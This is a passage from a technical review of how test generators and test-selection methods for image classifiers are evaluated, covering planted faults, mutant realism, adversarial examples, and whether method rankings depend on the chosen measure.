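The comparison with random images overstates TopoMap's advantage, because De Vita and colleagues picked the clusters after seeing where the mutants failed, which a tester looking for an unknown fault could not do. Choosing the best of many clusters would also give some advantage by chance. The 40 clusters for CIFAR-10 contain about 250 test images each. If contributors were scattered at random, their share would typically vary by about 3 percentage points between clusters, and the highest share would be about 7 points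 above the average. Contributors made up 57.0% of the chosen regions and 47.7% of the random images, so most of the difference could be luck. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a chance difference of 6 or 7 points, but the actual difference averaged almost 17 points, and was 29 for wrong labels, so the concentration there must be largely real.

This matters for comparing generators because most of them start from seeds. Suppose a fault affects only a region containing 2.5% of the images. The probability that 20 random seeds all miss that region is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. An attack could still produce an adversarial example from nearly every seed and get a score close to perfect, although none of its tests had come near the fault.

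### Faults beyond a small budget

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) planted faults that small changes to pixels should not be able to reveal. They fine-tuned eight ImageNet classifiers on biased sets of several hundred images. For example, one set contained palaces and castles, all labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. Tests on two small sets of held-out images confirmed that each network had learned the bias.

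Their test generator uses BigGAN, a network that generates an image of a requested class from random numbers. It adjusts the outputs of BigGAN's first six layers, which control features such as an object's shape and position, rather than the pixels of the finished image. It follows the gradient until the classifier assigns the other class with high confidence. Dunn and colleagues generated 200 tests per network, half in each direction, and checked how often the irrelevant feature had visibly changed as expected from the bias.

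| Classes | Irrelevant feature the network had learned | Tests showing it, first class to second | Tests showing it, second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Side of the handle | 15% | 16% |
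| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, lemon | With or without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The figure for lemons is probably low because BigGAN rarely generates images of lemons surrounded by leaves. Such a generator can reveal only faults involving features it has learned to vary.

Dunn and colleagues inferred the 0% figure for existing methods rather than measuring it. All 1,000 of the changed images they checked were further from their seeds than the usual L2 and L∞ limits allow, so an attack that stays within those limits could not have produced them. The argument is convincing for skies and tongues but less certain for colour strength, where a modest change to every pixel might be visible.

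PGD could almost certainly make the biased network classify palaces as castles, but a person would see no change in the images and so would learn nothing about the sky's role.

The percentages for the new method are also uncertain, because Dunn and colleagues judged the images by eye, knowing which change to look for, and because BigGAN may well draw clouds with castles more often than with palaces. The same team also generated tests for an unbiased classifier using the same pairs of classes. Counting the cloudier skies in those tests would have shown how much of the 67% was due to the fault.

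Dunn and colleagues also compared the methods using ordinary networks. They took tests that had fooled EfficientNet-B4, a highly accurate classifier, and ran them on two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. The resistant networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-attack tests but only 27% and 24% of the BigGAN tests. The researchers infer that the two methods find different faults, since training against one kind of failure helped much less with the other.

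That is plausible, but other factors could explain part of the gap. In their earlier study, people judged that only about 80% of the generated tests kept their original label, so up to a fifth of the "errors" on BigGAN tests may not be errors. The resistant networks may also be less accurate on BigGAN's images in general, which testing them on the unchanged seeds would have revealed. The gap was just 10 or 11 points for tests made against ResNet-50.

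### Collections of real faults

Nobody has to ask whether a real fault is realistic, at least in principle. Java researchers have Defects4J, a collection of 835 faults that developers fixed in 17 projects. For neural networks, Jahangirova and colleagues found five usable benchmarks with 490 faults in total: TFBugs2018, DeepLocalize, DeepFD, Defects4ML and SFData. They judged 305 of these faults suitable for study and checked each against four conditions:

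- the faulty code matches the original report;
- the fix matches the one in the report;
- the training data are those the developer used;
- the training data are realistic, for instance a known dataset instead of random numbers.

Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four. One entry in DeepFD came from a Stack Overflow question about a digit classifier that was stuck at 10% accuracy. The programmer had rescaled the training labels by mistake, and correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's "fix" also changes two activation functions and the batch size, so any difference between the two versions reflects much more than the original mistake. In an entry from DeepLocalize, someone had posted a list of target values to illustrate a problem, and the benchmark rearranged that list into eight columns and used it as the training data.

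Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the faults by running each faulty and fixed version 20 times. For faults in tensor shapes, they dropped the two conditions on training data, since arrays of incompatible sizes stop a program whatever values they contain. That left 90 faults, of which they reproduced 49. They could not examine a sixth benchmark, with 64 faults, because its download links no longer worked.

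Even faithful copies of these faults would often be useless for comparing test generators, because many of the failures are too obvious. SFData, which supplies 142 of the 305 faults, contains only tensor-shape errors, and a program that crashes needs no generated tests to expose the fault. A digit classifier with 10% accuracy fails on almost any image, so every generator would find the fault at once. Most of these benchmarks are meant for evaluating tools that locate or repair faults, and an obvious failure is good enough for that.

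Comparing test generators requires networks that are accurate on ordinary test data but contain a known fault. It also requires a repaired version of each network and independent inputs on which the fault matters. De Vita and colleagues used mutants because they knew of no comprehensive and realistic benchmark of faults.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Mutants are a reasonable replacement for real faults if the same tests expose both. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) checked this for neural networks using 86 non-crashing faults from four collections. Of these, 19 were in the training data and 67 were in the training program, most often in settings such as the learning rate or in the choice of activation function.

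They compared DeepCrime's mutants with those from DeepMutation++, which changes a network after training by adding noise to weights, switching off neurons or removing layers. They trained the repaired network, the faulty network and each DeepCrime mutant five times. For every test t, let f(t) be the share of runs in which the repaired network is right and the faulty one wrong, and m(t) the corresponding share for the mutant. They then calculated two numbers:

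coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t),

similarity = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t)).

Suppose three tests expose the mutant at rates m of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault at rates f of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The coupling strength is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83, so tests that expose the mutant mostly expose the real fault too. The similarity is only 1.0/2.4 = 0.42, because the third test always exposes the real fault and never exposes the mutant.

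DeepCrime's mutants scored significantly higher on both numbers. This supports making changes before training, but that approach is much slower. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, and training each of them five times takes 765 runs. Ahmed and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing networks after training was about 61 and 150 times faster.

The result compares how realistic the two kinds of mutant are, but a high score on these formulas does not by itself show that either kind is realistic enough. Some images are so hard that any two training runs may disagree about them, and these images raise both m and f even if the mutant and the real fault have nothing else in common. Scoring a second set of repaired networks as if they were mutants would show how much coupling comes from hard images alone.

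Some of the faults described as real may not be entirely real either. The 67 program faults came from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and Defects4ML. Jahangirova and colleagues found only 47 faults that met their conditions across all five benchmarks, so at least 20 of the 67 cannot be among those 47.

### Adversarial examples against known faults

These experiments provide materials for testing whether adversarial examples are a good proxy for bugs, but none of them runs that test. Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with real faults, and De Vita and colleagues compared regions of the input space with mutants, but neither study counted adversarial examples. Dunn and colleagues ran pixel attacks, but only on ordinary networks, not on the eight with planted faults. Kim and colleagues' altered images did not make the network err, so they were not adversarial examples.

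A direct comparison has to account for how killing is defined. In Ahmed and colleagues' version, a test kills, or exposes, a fault only if the sound network classifies the test correctly and the faulty network misclassifies it. The sound network misclassifies an adversarial example made against it, so the example could kill nothing, however many faults the other network contained, unless some retrained copies of the sound network happened to classify it correctly.

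Running each generator against the faulty network avoids this but creates the opposite problem. An attack exploits the exact weights of its target, so many of its adversarial examples will fail on the faulty network and pass on the sound one, whether or not the planted fault causes the failures. The tester therefore also needs to run the same generator against extra copies of the sound network, trained from different starting weights.

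Suppose an attack produces 1,000 tests against the faulty network, and the sound network classifies 700 of them correctly. If the same attack on an extra sound copy gives 690 such tests, the planted fault accounts for about ten at most, which is well within random variation. Another generator might produce only 80 such tests against the faulty network and 15 against the sound copy. It would produce far fewer adversarial examples but much better evidence that it had found the fault. Researchers could repeat this for many planted faults, count how many each generator exposes, and compare that count with its number of adversarial examples.

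## Choosing a measure and checking whether the ranking depends on it

Grouping errors or planting faults takes far more work than counting adversarial examples, and is worthwhile only if a second measure could change which method ranks highest. Several recent studies score the same methods with more than one measure, and in most of them the ranking depends on the measure.

### Four generators, five measures

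*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* compares DeepHunter and SINVAD with two other methods, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault identifies neurons whose activity is associated with wrong answers, then alters images to activate them. AdvGAN is an attack that trains a second network to produce, in a single step, a change to any image meant to cause a wrong answer. All four ran with default settings on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. The table shows which method ranked first on each measure.

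| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeds with at least one failure | AdvGAN, 99.1% | DeepFault, 90.0% | SINVAD, 100% |
| Share of generated tests that failed | AdvGAN, 99.1% | DeepFault, 90.0% | SINVAD, 100% |
| Visual distance from the seed (lower is better) | AdvGAN, 0.12 | DeepHunter, 0.23 | DeepHunter, 0.22 |
| Variation in the size of the change | SINVAD, 1.45 | SINVAD, 4.93 | DeepHunter, 4.56 |
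| Seconds per image | DeepFault, 0.18 | DeepFault, 0.97 | AdvGAN, 60 |

Each generator wins three or four of the 15 comparisons, so anyone who chose the measure after seeing the results could present any generator as the best.

On CIFAR-10, two of the measures rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. DeepFault finds failures for the largest share of seeds (90.0%), followed by AdvGAN (83.8%), DeepHunter (72.0%) and SINVAD (52.3%). SINVAD ranks first and DeepFault last on variation in the size of the change, which the researchers use to measure diversity.

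That measure of diversity is poor, however. It is the standard deviation of the L2 distance between each test and its seed, so a generator could score well by making the same kind of change to every image at varying strengths. It also tends to grow with the average distance, which was 28.75 for SINVAD and 4.47 for DeepHunter. Dividing each standard deviation by the corresponding average puts DeepHunter first, at 0.40, and SINVAD second, at 0.17.

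The two failure rates can also differ greatly. DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 6% of its tests failed. It makes many variants of each seed, and if each variant had an independent 6% chance of failing, about 21 per seed would be enough to reach 72%. For DeepFault and for AdvGAN, the two rates are equal, as they would be with one test per seed.

Some first-place results mean very little. SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet came from invalid inputs such as black images, and if SINVAD is excluded, DeepFault leads with 42.6%. DeepFault was the fastest generator on MNIST, at 0.178 seconds per image, but it succeeded on only 1% of the seeds. It therefore took about 18 seconds per success, while AdvGAN took under 16.

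### Selecting tests from a pool

Other researchers compare methods that select tests rather than generate them. A selection method picks which inputs from an unlabelled pool people should label first. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordering the whole pool from picking a subset and discarding the rest, though the top of an ordered list can serve as the subset.

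In test selection, the pool contains a fixed number of failures, so researchers can compare each method's ordering with the best possible one. Test generation has no such limit because a generator can always make more tests. Adversarial examples are part of the pool in selection, but they are the output in generation. A method that selects tests well may therefore be no help in generating them, but the choice of measure matters in both tasks.

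Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, propose a selection method that needs no access to the network's internals. They train a small network to imitate the one under test, make mutants of the imitation, and favour adversarial images on which many mutants' predictions change. They compare the method with eight others and random selection, using FGSM and JSMA images for two MNIST and two Fashion-MNIST networks.

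They scored the selections in several ways. One score is the number of failures found, divided by the maximum possible for a selection of that size. Another depends on how quickly a selection accumulates different kinds of mistake, where a kind is a pair such as "7 read as 1". They also retrained each network on the selected images and measured its accuracy on other adversarial images. The table gives averages over their 24 settings for six of the methods.

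| Selection method | Failures found | Kinds of mistake | Gain in accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest top probability | 0.924 | 0.586 | 5.6 points |
| Learning-based method | 0.911 | 0.502 | 8.8 points |
| Random selection | 0.890 | 0.474 | 11.7 points |
| Neuron coverage | 0.883 | 0.489 | 13.9 points |
| Surprise (distance) | 0.606 | 0.752 | 0.8 points |
| Density estimate | 0.224 | 0.705 | 9.5 points |

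The first method picks images for which the network's highest label probability is low. The last looks for images that produce neuron outputs rarely seen on the training data.

A different method leads each column. Surprise and the density estimate found the fewest failures but the most kinds of mistake. Retraining on the selections with the most kinds of mistake gave the smallest gain of the six. Rahman and Eisty rank the learning-based method third for the number of kinds of mistake it covers, but by these averages it is sixth of ten.

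Its lead in finding failures depends on the attack. On FGSM images it averaged 0.935, the best of any method, compared with 0.886 for random selection. On JSMA images it averaged 0.886, slightly below random selection at 0.895. Rahman and Eisty also measured how early the failures appeared within each selection and considered their method superior, although it averaged 0.4996 on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5.

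The figures may contain errors. In the first MNIST setting, random selection scored 0.871, although the network misclassified only 42% of the FGSM images. A random selection no larger than the number of failures should score about 0.42. A larger one could reach 0.871 by including 87% of the pool, but no method selecting that many images could score below 0.69, yet the density estimate scored 0.18. Six of the scores for kinds of mistake are above 1, the highest possible value, and all six belong to surprise and the density estimate. The methods may well differ as the table suggests, but calculation errors could account for part of the differences.

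### The same methods on clean and adversarial data

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more consistent comparison, keeping the measure the same while changing the data. Their method, NCIP, puts an image near the front if copies of the network saved during training disagree about it and the final network almost chose another label.

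They ordered pools of unaltered images and pools of adversarial examples from four attacks. An order scores 1 if all failures come first. The next table shows average scores over the six networks they tested on both kinds of data.

| Method | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| NCIP | 0.913 | 0.937 |
| NNS | 0.902 | 0.872 |
| DeepGini | 0.899 | 0.895 |
| TDPR | 0.891 | 0.946 |
| Random order | 0.576 | 0.834 |

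DeepGini ranks images higher when the network spreads its probability over several labels, and NNS also uses the network's uncertainty about similar images. TDPR trains a separate model to identify failures from how the network's predictions change during training.

Among the 13 methods, TDPR ranks ninth on clean images but first on adversarial ones, while NNS falls from second to eleventh. Anyone who chose a method by its results on adversarial examples would pick TDPR, although eight others were better at finding natural errors on these networks. NCIP is a safer choice because it ranks first on clean images and second on adversarial ones.

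The adversarial pools also leave less room to tell methods apart. If a share p of the pool fails, a random order scores on average

0.5 / (1 − p/2).

Random order scored 0.834, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.8. When about four in five images fail, even a poor method finds many failures. Among the first 500 adversarial images, the six best methods averaged between 0.962 and 0.966. NCIP is sixth, although Liu and colleagues describe it as second best, but the gap of 0.004 between first and sixth hardly matters.

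They combined the four attacks into one pool, so the scores don't show whether the ranking changes from one attack to another. They acknowledge that different attack settings could change some of the rankings.

### Counting clusters instead of failures

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call it "highly misleading" to compare selection methods by how many failures they find. They count clusters of similar errors instead, using the procedure from Aghababaeyan and colleagues. A selection's score is the number of clusters it reaches, divided by the number of selected tests or the total number of clusters, whichever is smaller.

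CAFD, their own selection method, predicts failures from the network's outputs, the labels of nearby training images, and a list of things visible in the picture, obtained with a model trained on images and captions. The comparison used natural test images and six selection budgets for each of three networks. Some of the results are below.

| Dataset | Tests selected | CAFD | DeepGini | Lowest top probability | DATIS |
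|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,200 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

CAFD came first in all 18 comparisons, but the order of the other methods changed. DATIS, which checks whether nearby training images have the label that the network predicted, was always second on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it tied for second with a budget of 100 tests but was fifth of six with a budget of 1,200. A comparison at a single budget would not have shown this change.

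Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report only clusters, so it is unclear whether counting failures would have ranked these methods differently. It probably would not have for small selections, because ImageNet has 5,801 clusters, and few of the failures among 500 tests would share a cluster unless some clusters were very large.

Published percentages also need checking, because they depend on what the difference is divided by. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report a 22% improvement on CIFAR-10 with 100 tests, based on scores of 0.75 and 0.68. That is 75 clusters instead of 68, or about 10% more. They get 22% by dividing the difference by the distance from 0.68 to a perfect score (0.07/0.32).

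### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

A single number can summarise how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and on average 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose that adversarial examples rank four generators in the order A, B, C, D, while error clusters rank them C, A, D, B. Four generators make six pairs:

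| Pair | Ahead by adversarial examples | Ahead by clusters | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes |
| A and C | A | C | No |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | C | No |
| B and D | B | D | No |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

The two rankings agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. For a random pair of these four generators, the adversarial ranking predicts which one reaches more clusters no better than a coin toss.

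A beats B and D on both measures, so a tester can still drop those two. The choice between A and C depends on which measure is closer to what the tester needs.

Tau ignores the size of the differences. If A found 910 adversarial examples and B found 900, a second run could easily reverse their order, and τ would fall from 0 to −0.33. It therefore helps to calculate τ between repeated runs of the *same* measure first. If those runs agree only weakly, we should expect weak agreement between two different measures too.

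With so few methods, two rankings can also agree by chance. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in 24 and have a τ of at least 0.67 one time in six. A convincing result needs similar agreement on several networks.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, ranking the generators by the share of seeds with a failure gives the same order as ranking them by speed (τ = +1), and the reverse of the order given by variation in the size of the change (τ = −1).

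For Rahman and Eisty's ten methods, τ between failures found and kinds of mistake is only 0.07. Leaving out two of the methods, surprise and the density estimate, raises it to 0.64, so the two measures mostly agree about the other eight methods.

The τ between the rankings of Liu and colleagues' 13 methods on clean and adversarial images is about 0.3. Five of those methods scored within about 0.002 of one another on clean images, so their order there is close to arbitrary. The large changes in rank for TDPR and NNS are better evidence that the ranking depends on the type of image. Without those two methods, τ rises to 0.58.

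### Steps for a comparison

Researchers can design a comparison of test generators in eight steps. They should settle the first four before running anything.

1. Write down the requirement. *RBT4DNN* (2025) splits each requirement into a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For example, if a red or yellow light controls the car's lane, the network must slow the car down. The bank could require that if a clerk can read a digit, the network reads it the same way. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) instead counts every change from the network's answer on the seed as a failure, and says plainly that this concerns the stability of decisions and not their correctness.

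2. If the requirement is robustness to small changes, count adversarial examples directly. The distance and the perturbation budget should reflect what an attacker could do or what happens in normal use. The main score should be the number of seeds on which each generator succeeds, because a hundred variants of one seed add little.

3. For any other requirement, add a second measure and decide in advance which one settles the ranking. Error clusters suit a search for varied natural errors, and planted faults suit a search for known types of mistake. If the tests are for retraining, accuracy on newly collected images is more relevant. Counting the different wrong labels is cheap but crude: MNIST has only ten labels, so productive generators will soon reach the maximum. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists six named aspects on which researchers evaluate generators, from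 coverage to efficiency, which gives every new method several chances to win something.

4. Give every generator the same seeds and perturbation budget. Compare them once with equal numbers of tests and once with equal running time, since a larger test suite tends to score higher whatever it contains. Preparation time can matter too. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out the time needed to train its image generators, which is reasonable when every method reuses a trained one but would be unfair to FGSM, which needs no such training.

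5. Include a plain attack such as PGD, and a random baseline. For generators, this means random changes of the same size, and for selection methods, random picks from the pool. An implausible random score, like the 0.871 in Rahman and Eisty's figures, can also reveal a mistake in the calculation.

6. Count only valid failures, estimated by blind labelling of a random sample from each generator. For *RBT4DNN*, several researchers independently checked 30 failures per requirement for realism and for whether the input met the condition. That is enough to notice a serious problem, but an estimate from 30 images has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, which is too large for separating similar generators.

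7. Repeat the comparison with at least two dissimilar attacks, several networks and several training runs of each network. Report each attack separately. If the order changes between two training runs of the same network, a difference between measures on a single run is weak evidence.

8. Publish the full ranking on each measure, together with τ and the pairs that change places. Averaging the ranks hides the disagreement. In the invented example, A would come first with an average rank of 1.5 and C second with 2, and readers would not learn that C reached the most clusters.

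The labelling takes little time. Suppose the bank compares four generators with PGD and random changes, and two people each label 400 reported failures from each of the six methods. At two seconds per judgement, the 4,800 judgements would take about two hours and 40 minutes of work in total.

Training copies of the digit reader with and without crossed sevens, to see which generators expose the gap, would mostly cost computing time.
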